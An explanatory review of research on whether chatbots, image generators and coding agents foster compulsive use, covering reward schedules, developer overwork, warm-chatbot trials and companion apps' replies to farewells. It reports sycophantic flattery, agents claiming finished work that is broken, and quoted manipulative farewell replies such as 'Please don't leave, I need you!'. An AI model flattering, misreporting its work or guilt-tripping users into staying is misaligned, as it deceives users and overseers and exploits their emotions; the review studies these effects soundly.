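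Chatbots also reveal their answers gradually, a little like reels that stop one at a time. Chen and colleagues studied this on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. To save money, the site sometimes replayed a stored answer, which appeared almost at once, instead of generating a new one word by word. A random draw helped decide which version a visitor saw. Among answers to the same prompt, appearing at once lowered an answer's chance of winning a decisive vote by about 26 percentage points. The 265 texts that received decisive votes in both forms won 57% of the time when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters more often called the instant version superficial or incorrect, although the words were identical.

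Showing an answer gradually makes it seem better, but it had no detectable effect on whether visitors asked another question. Few of them did, because many of the prompts were short or set as exercises. Chen and colleagues suggest that people either value work they can see or find unfolding text easier to read, and neither explanation requires the suspense of waiting for a prize.

### Four patterns in chatbot design

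M. Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon applied the slot-machine comparison to chatbots in *The dark addiction patterns of current AI chatbot interfaces* (2025). A dark pattern is a design that steers people into acting against their own interests. Shen and Yoon connected features of chatbots to neuroscience research on what makes the brain release dopamine. *Four dark addiction patterns in AI chatbot interfaces including dopamine mechanisms* (2026), an online summary of their paper, gives the resulting list:

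- Unpredictable responses: each attempt produces a slightly different output, and uncertainty about a reward tends to increase dopamine release.
- Immediate visual presentation: words that appear one by one or fade in act as signals that a reward is coming, like the graphics on a slot machine.
- Notifications: email alerts give the impression that the chatbot wants to talk and cares about the user.
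- Empathetic and agreeable replies: feeling understood is a social reward, which can also activate dopamine neurons.

Shen and Yoon inferred dopamine's role from other research rather than measuring dopamine in chatbot users. But varied wording in a chatbot's replies is not the same as an uncertain reward, and the evidence that uncertainty itself raises dopamine is mixed.

The list also combines different kinds of reward. Notifications, like email, are closer to a variable-interval schedule. Agreeable replies are highly predictable, because models tend to agree with and flatter their users, which is called sycophancy.

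Morgan and Ackerman, in *Co-Creative Vulnerability*, also treat praise as a reinforcer. They compare a chatbot's "that's a brilliant idea!" to the flashing lights and cheerful sounds of a video game, and suggest that people are especially open to such praise during creative work, when they share unfinished ideas. Their position paper presents no data and calls for user studies of chatbots and image generators. If they are right about praise, chatbots could be hard to stop using even without unpredictable rewards.

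### The "AI Genie"

In a 2026 paper, Shen, Yoon and three co-authors analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described their own chatbot use as addictive. They concluded that much of the attraction was what they call the "AI Genie", the ability to get exactly what you want with very little effort. This explanation, which is central to their paper, depends on reliable rewards. Chatbots offer practically unlimited topics, characters and conversations, which users can customise in detail just by writing a prompt. One user wanted a very unusual kind of interaction and got it, although "it may not have been written well". Another could not resist trying new ideas for stories.

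A rat that gets food for every press will also keep pressing, but it stops when it is full. A person who has finished one story can immediately think of another, so satisfying one wish doesn't have to end the session. This may be why the lack of limits matters to the explanation, along with the low effort.

The Reddit entries give the Genie account more direct support than the slot-machine account. Shen and colleagues used the earlier list of design patterns to guide their analysis, and report that users' descriptions matched agreeable replies and instant feedback, but do not report a match for unpredictable responses. Instant feedback appeared in only two entries, while 13 mentioned agreeableness and 22 mentioned customisation in roleplay. But people can respond to a schedule of rewards without being able to describe it. A gambler, for example, is more likely to call a machine exciting than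 to mention its odds. One user who found AI search especially addictive praised "the variety of new responses", which could fit either explanation.

*Is GPT Use Associated with Addiction?* (2025) surveyed 22 graduate students who used GPT tools extensively in their research. Some said their mood depended on the result, and one felt happy when an answer was correct and sometimes frustrated when it wasn't, which resembles winning and losing on a slot machine. Fourteen felt bad when they couldn't use the tool, but mostly because they needed it for a task. People might feel the same if any useful tool stopped working.

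### What should happen as models improve

The two explanations make different predictions about better models. Suppose each try at a request succeeds with probability q, whatever happened on earlier tries. The chance that the first success comes on try n is (1 − q)^(n − 1) × q, and the mean number of tries is 1/q. The last column of the table uses the learning rule from the previous section to show the surprise when a user who expects q gets a success worth 1.

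| Chance of success per try (q) | Mean number of tries (1/q) | Chance that five tries all fail | Surprise at a success (1 − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 59% | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 17% | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3% | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | Less than 0.0001% | 0.05 |

If each attempt has a 30% chance of giving the user what they want (q = 0.3), they will often have to retry and can't tell how many tries it will take. At q = 0.95, the first try usually works. Better models should therefore weaken compulsion that comes from unpredictability, as in the slot-machine account, and strengthen compulsion that comes from getting what you want, as in the Genie account. If the slot-machine account is right, compulsive users should retry the same request many times, mostly with unreliable tools. If the Genie account is right, they should retry less as tools improve but make more new requests.

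A very poor model, however, at first becomes less predictable as it improves. Uncertainty peaks at q = 0.5, so predictability falls as q rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and increases only beyond that point.

Users may also move to harder requests. Suppose an image generator draws a cat correctly 95% of the time, and a user wants a comic with 20 pictures of that cat. If each picture succeeds independently, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A user who has to regenerate the whole comic after any mistake will need 2.8 attempts on average, nearly as many as with the weaker model. A user who can replace single pictures will need to generate only about 21 on average, with much less uncertainty. How a tool lets people correct mistakes could therefore matter as much as the quality of its model.

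Chatbots already seem to answer everyday questions acceptably too often for a strong comparison with slot machines. If 9% of answers are unacceptable, as in the WhatsApp study, q is 0.91 and users need an average of 1.1 tries. For creative requests, q is harder to estimate because the user decides what counts as a success and may become more demanding as the pictures improve.

### How often people retry

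Records show that people often retry when generating images. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023) found a median of four or five prompts per session in two datasets, compared with one query in web search. The means were 10 and 14, which indicates that a minority of sessions were very long. These figures come from early image generators and may not reflect how often people retry with current ones.

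De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined about six million prompts from October 2023 to April 2024 on CivitAI, a website where people share image models and pictures. They report that 40–50% of submissions were exact repeats. About 47% of users repeated prompts in every month they were active, while 39% never did. This repetition resembles pulling a slot machine's lever, but users might also repeat a prompt to collect several good versions, or request several pictures at once and share them all. The records don't show whether users were satisfied or had meant to stop.

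Making retries easier changes how people work. *The role of interface design on prompt-mediated creativity in Generative AI* (2023) compared users of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with users of Pick-a-Pic, a service that made a new version of a picture each time someone rated the last one. Pick-a-Pic users tried fewer different prompts, and the gap grew as they continued. But the median user submitted about the same number of prompts on each service, 12 on Pick-a-Pic and 11 on Stable Diffusion. Easy retries seem to have replaced rewriting prompts without making the typical user much more active. People chose which service to use, so some of the difference could come from who used each one.

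Chatbot records are just as hard to interpret. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) gives the example of a user who asked for 20 creative ideas for a children's summer camp, and then for 20 more. The researchers classified the second request as a new attempt without feedback. The user may have disliked the first ideas and hoped for better luck, which would fit the slot-machine account, or liked them and wanted more, which would fit the Genie account. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that correction and repeated revision predicted longer engagement, especially when students had academic or professional goals. Students who need to finish a job application have a good reason to continue that neither account covers.

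### Experiments on persistence

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of unpredictability in AI output. Such an experiment could give two groups pictures of the same average quality. One group would get a good picture on every third try, and the other would get good ones at random. Researchers would measure how long people continued, including after the good pictures stopped. Existing studies test other parts of the comparison with slot machines.

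The best evidence on delay comes from Chen and colleagues. Some chatbots on the French website were slower than usual on busy days, for reasons unrelated to what visitors asked. In 324,029 conversations, doubling the wait for the first answers lowered the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. Most of the drop came in the slowest fifth of conversations. ChatGPT users were also less likely to continue after slow replies. Faster answers therefore keep people going. The gambling comparison predicts this, but so does the Genie account, because waiting is a kind of effort. The researchers did not test whether unpredictable waits affect people differently from steady ones.

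Robayo-Pinzon, Rojas-Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) use and dependence*, tried to measure how rewarding AI is compared with money. They asked 420 university students in Bogotá to imagine giving up AI tools for one, two or four weeks in return for a payment they would receive either immediately or three months later. The offers rose from 10,000 Colombian pesos, about $2.41, to 100,000. The smallest payment a student would accept shows how much that student values AI.

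The average switching points ranged from 1,595 to 3,476 pesos, all below the smallest offer, so most students apparently preferred even $2.41 to a week of AI. The averages and their spread are consistent with every student having scored either zero or 10,000 pesos. If that is how the scoring worked, the study can't show how much the keenest users would have demanded to give up AI for a week. The switching points were not significantly related to scores on a questionnaire about AI dependence.

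It is also odd that students wanted less money to give up AI for four weeks than for one, and less when the payment came later. *Social media sites users' choice between utilitarian and informational reinforcers*, an earlier study with a similar method, found the opposite on both points for social media. Robayo-Pinzon and colleagues suggest that people value AI mainly for immediate needs, but some students may not have thought hard about imaginary payments. Isbulan, Ergene and Demirhan (2026), in *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*, cite the Bogotá study as evidence that AI use was more reinforcing than money under certain conditions, but that study's averages give little support for this reading.

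A randomised trial provides a better test because it recorded what people said they had done rather than what they would do for imaginary money. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games every day. Of the 65 people in each group who answered a follow-up survey, 14 had continued with the chatbot after the study ended and 40 had continued with the word games. Six said they were still using the chatbot, and 26 said they were still playing. For most people, the chatbot's varied replies were not enough to create a lasting habit, but a trial of this size could easily miss a problem that affects one user in a hundred.

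## Why do some people find it hard to stop prompting coding agents?

A developer using a coding agent describes a change in ordinary language, waits while the agent edits and runs the code, checks the result, and writes the next instruction. *Just one more prompt*, an essay about developers who struggle to stop, describes one round as taking about thirty seconds. Each round may produce a working feature, an error, or code that seems to work but fails when someone uses it.

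Programming by hand has more interruptions than prompting an agent. "Earlier, you'd stop because you got stuck," the software founder Bhavin Sheth said in LeadDev's *The "just one more prompt" era is here* (2026), which draws on interviews with nearly a dozen professional and amateur developers. Chuck, a security architect also interviewed, spends much of his free time vibe coding (building software by prompting an agent while reading little or none of the code). He often continues into the early morning and sometimes naps in his car at work. Naz Avo, another founder, skipped sleep because he hadn't reached his daily usage limits.

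Well-known programmers have described similar habits. Andrej Karpathy, who coined the term "vibe coding", spends 16 hours a day instructing agents, according to Axios' *AI agents are scrambling power users' brains* (2026). Quentin Rousseau, the technical head of a software company, couldn't sleep for months after switching to agents and eventually needed medication. In LeadDev's *'Addictive' agentic coding has developers losing sleep* (2026), Eren Celebi, an engineer at the advertising firm WPP, says nobody makes him work late: "I can't get myself to get up from the computer."

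Agents can also keep working when the developer leaves. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that on 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee ran the company's coding agent, Codex, for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. These are hours of computer time, and the employees may have been asleep for many of them.

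The personal accounts can't show how common sleepless nights are, because reporters looked for people with a story to tell. Coddy, a company that teaches programming, surveyed developers and classed 41% of them as "Hooked" because they reported at least three of four signs of compulsive use. But one of the signs was losing track of time, which also happens to people who are enjoying their work.

### How closely the loop resembles a slot machine

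In *The Slot Machine Effect*, the developer Dave Merwin estimates that about half of his requests succeed at once, a quarter need a few revisions and a quarter fail badly. Immediate success is hardest to predict when the odds are about even, as they are here. Merwin once asked Google's Gemini repeatedly to fix part of a web application, although he could have written the code himself. He grew angrier with each failure, and when the fix finally worked he "had this amazing feeling". His rewards came on something close to a variable-ratio schedule, because each new prompt was another chance of success.

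Checking on a running agent is more like checking email, because looking doesn't make a result arrive sooner. A single long task gives slow feedback, but developers can run several at once. With six agents that each take half an hour, a result arrives every five minutes on average.

Some of the pull comes from paying in advance rather than from unpredictability. Karpathy said on a podcast that he feels "extremely nervous" when he has unused tokens near the end of the month. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process. His subscription includes a fixed supply, so, like Avo, he had already paid for something he would lose if he didn't use it. If he paid only for the tokens he used, stopping early would save him money.

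### Flow and "dark flow"

In *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, an essay for the AI education group fast.ai, Rachel Thomas (2026) compares vibe coding to the absorbed state of slot machine players. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi used "flow" to mean full absorption in an activity where a person's skills meet the challenge and there are "clear clues as to how well one is performing". A rock climber, for instance, soon knows whether a hold was a good choice. Slot players can be just as absorbed without using any skill, which gambling researchers call "dark flow".

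Thomas argues that vibe coding, like gambling, lacks reliable feedback and real control. People may take weeks to discover that their code is bad, and they can't easily tell whether their skills match the task. They feel in control because the agent offers them choices, but these can lead them away from designs they would have chosen themselves. The growing amount of code also feels like progress, much as a slot machine's cheerful sounds make a loss feel like a win. Thomas's main example is the programmer Armin Ronacher, who spent two months prompting and barely sleeping, and built many tools that he hardly used.

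The argument assumes that people are absorbed in working with agents. *The Vibe Paradox* (Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recording electrical activity from the scalps of 11 programmers while each worked for 20 minutes with an agent and 20 with a chat assistant. The study compared activity on the left and right sides of the front of the brain, a common measure of how strongly people are drawn towards what they are doing. With the agent, this measure stayed near neutral, even when people worked on their own projects. Mental effort was, if anything, higher than with the chat assistant.

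Neither flow nor dark flow would predict this result. But only five people used the agent on their own project, and the headset failed to record a usable signal from two of them, so the finding about personal projects is based on three people. Twenty minutes in a laboratory may also be too short to produce the state that keeps someone up until 5 a.m.

There is better evidence that feedback on quality is unclear. In a survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 41% often saw agents report that they had finished when parts were missing or broken, and 39% often got plausible but incorrect output. Schutz and colleagues observed that people using the agent mostly checked the running application, while people using the chat assistant read the code. Someone checking the application would notice within seconds that a button does nothing, but could miss a security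 hole in the code behind a working button.

It is less certain how often such faults reach users. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research, cites data from 22,000 developers in which bugs and incidents grew several times faster than the gains from AI. But *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out to double its output with AI, and found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed or repaired. Human reviewers there increasingly approved changes without comment, so some faults may have gone unnoticed.

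Thomas's claim about false control applies mainly to people who don't read the code. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that experienced developers plan and supervise what agents do. They can improve their odds with clearer instructions or a good set of tests, just as people can by rewriting a prompt for a picture. Thomas accepts that skill and context help, but argues that their effect is hard to predict. A developer could therefore have real control and still overestimate it.

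### When developers misjudge their own speed

Thomas relies on a randomised trial by the AI evaluation organisation METR for the claim that output can feel like progress when it isn't. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. For each task, the equivalent of a coin flip decided whether they could use AI.

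Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI than they would have without it.

Becker and colleagues warned against applying the slowdown to other settings or later tools. The developers knew their projects unusually well, and fewer than half had previously used Cursor, the main AI code editor in the trial. The models, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are also far behind current ones. The trial is still good evidence that experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time. It didn't test whether they found the tool hard to stop using, and a person who believes that AI saves time has an ordinary reason to keep using it.

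METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (plausible range: 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because 30–50% of the developers kept some tasks out of the trial that they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. It considers the results very weak evidence of how much AI now speeds people up.

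Those refusals show that developers rely on agents, but not that they use them compulsively. The refusals could look like dependence because METR paid $50 an hour for work the developers chose themselves, and one developer said his head would explode if he did too much "the old fashioned way". But another avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would take him 20 hours by hand, and anyone might refuse to do ten times the work.

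By November 2026, agents had become much more capable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's measurements of the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

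### What is left of the argument when agents succeed

The amount of code developers produce can exaggerate how much they achieve, even though the 2025 slowdown no longer supports the claim that those who feel faster are mistaken. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined a report that Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and estimated that coding agents had raised a researcher's total output by about 2.5 times. Kwa was cautious even about that estimate, partly because some of the output was "barely useful code" that nobody would have written by hand, such as a tool at METR for drawing the links between a project's tasks. Another reason was that people may code more than they should because it is fun.

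These researchers probably got much more done, so their experience differs from a loss disguised as a win, which is always a loss. Ronacher's unused tools fit Thomas's argument better, because he felt great about building them but got little from them afterwards.

Results may also still be unpredictable as agents improve, because developers, like people who make pictures, may move on to harder requests. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it is equally likely to succeed or fail, so however good a model becomes, it will fail about half the time on some tasks. Agents may also be less reliable in everyday work than tests suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style projections with OpenAI's internal data. Its figures imply that in September, OpenAI's models were 80% reliable only on real tasks that would take a person up to about 12 minutes.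 Some of the real tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

Success can also keep people prompting. Chuck was finally able to build "27 years worth of ideas", and Doug Sims, an engineer at Paramount, compared himself to a child in a candy shop. When *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) asked about work done with agents, only one of 44 respondents said it would have happened anyway, but more slowly. Much of the work was exploration or tasks that people would otherwise have put off. This fits the "AI Genie" account, in which people return because they can get what they want with little effort. Sims used to stay up late when he was onto something new, but now, he said, "it feels like I'm onto something new every day". If agents failed less often, people like him could end up staying up even later.

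### Pressure from employers

Competition between coworkers is a simpler explanation for some heavy use. An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that tracked token use by the company's more than 85,000 staff. Fortune (2026) reported in April that it listed the top 250 users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Staff used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and some left agents running for hours just to raise their numbers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. The leaderboard later came down.

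Amazon told staff that token use wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but several employees feared that managers were tracking it. One described "so much pressure" to use the tools (Fortune, May). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 spent too little on tokens (Shopifreaks, *Meta employees compete on an internal AI token leaderboard*, 2026).

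A person who runs an agent all night to climb a leaderboard is responding to a predictable reward. If they stop when the leaderboard disappears, they were probably drawn to the ranking rather than to the agent itself.

### Does AI lengthen the working day?

Several studies have measured working time, using different methods and samples. He and colleagues analysed 28 months of records from the company that set out to double its output. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a study by Multitudes, which tracks software teams, and LeadDev's March article describes one by the workplace-monitoring firm ActivTrak. LeadDev also ran its own survey, reported in *AI coding is addictive. Engineers are paying the price* (2026). *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) examined when developers made commits, which are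 saved changes to their code.

| Source | Who or what | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 802 developers at one company | Active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and activity outside office hours from 7% to 11% |
| Scientific American, on Multitudes | More than 500 developers | 19.6% more commits outside usual hours |
| LeadDev, on ActivTrak | 163,638 employees, in many kinds of job | 46% more productive hours on Saturdays and 58% more on Sundays |
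| LeadDev's own survey | People who work in software engineering | 45% work longer hours than a year ago, compared with 38% in the 2025 survey |
| *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement* | Commits with and without AI-written code | 37.2% of those with AI code came outside working hours, compared with 35.8% of the rest |

Most of these findings suggest somewhat longer or later work, but the two based on the most detailed coding records show small changes. He and colleagues also found that the working day, from first to last recorded activity, grew by about 40 minutes, but they caution that their measures overstate any change in hours. The large percentage rises in weekend work could amount to little extra time if few people worked weekends before.

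None of these studies assigned AI at random, so they can't establish that it caused the change. Multitudes' chief executive, Lauren Peate, said its interviews suggested that developers felt pressure to produce more. But researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that staff at one American technology company worked longer and took on more tasks even though the company hadn't ordered them to use AI. Some sent prompts during lunch and meetings, or just before leaving their desks.

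Work can become more intense even when the day stays the same length, although people's experiences differ. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 31% of technical staff who used agents said agents increased their mental load, while 51% said agents reduced it. In the survey of 203 developers, half said agents reduced their workload but also rated at least five kinds of supervision as very or extremely demanding.

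### Long hours that are not compulsive

Long hours may mean that people are getting a lot done and enjoying the work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of code changes per developer nearly doubled within ten months of the target. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase, and the added changes were larger and included more new features and bug fixes. Of the 203 developers, 72% said agents made coding more enjoyable. Axios notes that programmers worked through the night to meet deadlines long before AI. Alon Sabi, a developer, told LeadDev that he sometimes goes to bed later because he is excited about a project, but also goes for more walks because he can plan an agent's next task away from the screen.

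Failed attempts to stop would be better evidence of compulsion than long hours. Avo worked late for a couple of months, then decided to close his laptop by 6 p.m. every day. He told LeadDev that his work improved, and his ability to keep to that limit suggests he still had control. *Just one more prompt* retells stories from Reddit that suggest a loss of control, though they are second-hand and anonymous. One engineer jumps up from his desk every night, slams the door and sprints out of the room to stop himself from opening another session. Another person drove 76 minutes at night to fetch a laptop because they couldn't bear to be away from their unused credits.

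It would also help to know whether people keep prompting when the results aren't worth the time. Merwin may have done so when he kept prompting Gemini instead of writing the code himself, and Ronacher seems to have done so for two months. Researchers could ask developers to choose a stopping time each evening, record when they stop, and have them judge the night's code a week later. A developer who often works past the chosen time but keeps most of the code may just be bad at planning. Someone who wants to stop but works past the chosen time night after night, and throws most of the code away, would fit the definition of compulsive use much better.

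## Why do people return to chatbots for company, and how far is that by design?

Shen and colleagues analysed Reddit users' accounts of their chatbot use and found that loneliness was a common factor, as was the chatbot's ability to fill a role that the person felt was missing. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* quotes some of these users. One had no romantic options in real life and used a chatbot to "create stories and day dream". Another wondered "why humanity refused me the kindness that a robot was offering me".

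Other people go to a chatbot for advice and find comfort there. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 228 Americans to describe a personal problem and rate what they would want from a conversation about it. Some rated a conversation with a person close to them, and others rated one with an AI. The first group wanted much more understanding and recognition than the second, but both wanted about equally useful advice. In a second experiment, 391 people discussed a problem with a chatbot. Those who got an agreeable version found it no more informative than a neutral version was to others, but they felt more understood and valued, the kind of support people in the first experiment had wanted mostly from someone close to them.

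People feel lonely and want to be understood even without chatbots, so we can't judge from these feelings how much a chatbot's design contributes to their return. Researchers can find out by changing only the chatbot's manner.

### Turning warmth up and down

Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, did this with 3,534 British adults. They call a chatbot "relationship-seeking" if it jokes, expresses simulated emotion, claims to have had experiences, shares things about itself and shows a personal interest in the user. A relationship-avoiding chatbot is formal and impersonal.

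They controlled this behaviour with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add at one layer to push the model's replies in a chosen direction:

h ← h + λv

Here h is the model's internal numbers at that layer, v is the steering vector, and λ sets its strength. Kirk and colleagues started with thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They adjusted v until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. They tested five settings of λ on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0, the model behaved as usual.

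Written instructions to be warm or cold would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a model to ignore them. When the researchers tested this with requests such as "act more like a tool", models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned a version, a topic (personal matters or British politics), and a model that either could or could not draw on earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. They were also randomly assigned a version, but people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, so comparisons between the studies are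 weaker than comparisons within them.

### What four weeks of warmth did

This table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones. All the measures use scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference with relationship-seeking models | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2, not significant | Little change in the difference |
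| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell with all models, faster with relationship-seeking ones |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose with all models, faster with relationship-seeking ones |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | Little change |
| Intention to seek AI company in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for earlier intentions |

Most of these effects peaked at λ = 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel about robots that look almost human. They also tested 100 commercial and open models and found that models became more relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model matched a setting of about λ = 0.3, fairly close to the peak.

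Talking about personal matters also led people to rely on the model more than talking about politics did, whatever the model's manner. The gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Intention to seek AI company was 7.5 points higher among those who discussed personal matters. The model's memory of past conversations made little difference to most outcomes, perhaps partly because relationship-seeking models seemed to remember more even when they had no memory.

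Using the models for a month had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health. Relationship-seeking models improved people's mood slightly more than relationship-avoiding ones right after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over time. After four weeks, the two groups were about equal on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing, and on another of loneliness and social connection. People who had discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had only one session, while the politics group's was better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the personal conversations missed an opportunity to help people, rather than directly harming them.

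### Wanting without liking, or the end of novelty?

Kirk and colleagues interpret falling appeal and rising sadness as a sign that wanting was separating from liking, as in Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction. Their results support the weaker conclusion that a warm manner makes people more attached to a chatbot.

Ratings of how engaging the relationship-seeking models were fell only slightly, by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month. Ratings of the relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19 points a session, or nearly 4 points over the month. More than half of the narrowing of the gap between the two therefore came from people finding the relationship-avoiding models more engaging. The rest looks like ordinary loss of novelty, since a joke or a show of concern is less striking the twentieth time.

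The evidence for wanting is weaker still. It rests mainly on one weekly survey item, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", and people can feel sad that conversations are over without feeling driven to start another. Most of the rise also came in the final week of the study, when people were about to lose the model for good, so it may reflect that loss rather than a growing drive to use it.

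Novelty can't explain why people who had used relationship-seeking models were more interested in AI company afterwards. A single session had no such effect a month later, so repeated use seems to matter. But at the end, repeated users of these models still found them 4 points more engaging than the other group found theirs, so they could have wanted more AI company simply because they liked their models more.

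For 23% of participants, sadness rose over the month while liking fell, which the researchers call a sign of dependency forming. But sadness rose for about 68% of all participants and liking fell for about 41%, so if the two trends were unrelated, 28% would show both. The combination was therefore less common than chance would predict. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model, one more showed the combination than with a relationship-avoiding model. For every 11 people who had personal conversations with a relationship-seeking model, one more showed it than when people discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding model.

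At the end, participants were told that the servers would shut down and that they could either say goodbye to their model or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% chose to do it. Their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of people who had only one session. This may show attachment, but it could also be good manners after a month of conversations. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm models but also fairly common with the coldest, so relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models did not differ significantly overall.

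The researchers set the timetable and paid people to follow it, so the trial could not directly observe compulsive use, such as staying up all night with the model or trying and failing to quit. A better test of wanting would leave the chatbot available after payments end and count how often people return. The smaller companion-chatbot trial described earlier came close to this, and few people said they were still using the chatbot at follow-up. The average person may become a little attached to a warm chatbot and then stop using it, while a few people have much more trouble stopping.

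### What companion apps say when users leave

Some companion apps try to stop users from leaving, which the warm models in the Oxford trial did not do. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in 12–23% of conversations in three datasets and in more than half of some very long ones. An app can use a farewell as a sign that the user is about to leave.

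The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user for four messages, then the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times per app and judged whether each reply to the farewell used emotional manipulation. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

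To measure the effect of such replies, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received a randomly chosen reply and could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies in an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

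| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the six apps | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds stayed | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | – | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| A hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13% | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
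| Pressure to answer: "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues summarise the hook's effect as up to 14 times more engagement after the goodbye. The multiple is so large because people who got a neutral reply hardly ever wrote again. In absolute terms, the hook kept people about 80 seconds longer.

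The hook made people stay out of curiosity, not enjoyment. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after 5 minutes of chat and after 15. As in the earlier experiment with uncertain points, part of the attraction is finding out. The hook is the clearest use of an uncertain reward in any of these designs, but it needs only one unanswered question, not a long history of unpredictable wins.

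Other replies made people angry enough to answer back. One participant wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to go, and 43% answered politely. Some offered to come back later, even after the chatbot had pretended to grab them.

The study shows that a reply can delay someone's departure by a minute or so, but not that the person comes back more often or struggles to stay away. The most forceful replies might drive users away, because they raised people's stated intention to quit. The hook did not raise it, although people still saw it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tracked both session length and cancellations would therefore have good reason to keep the hook and drop the rest.

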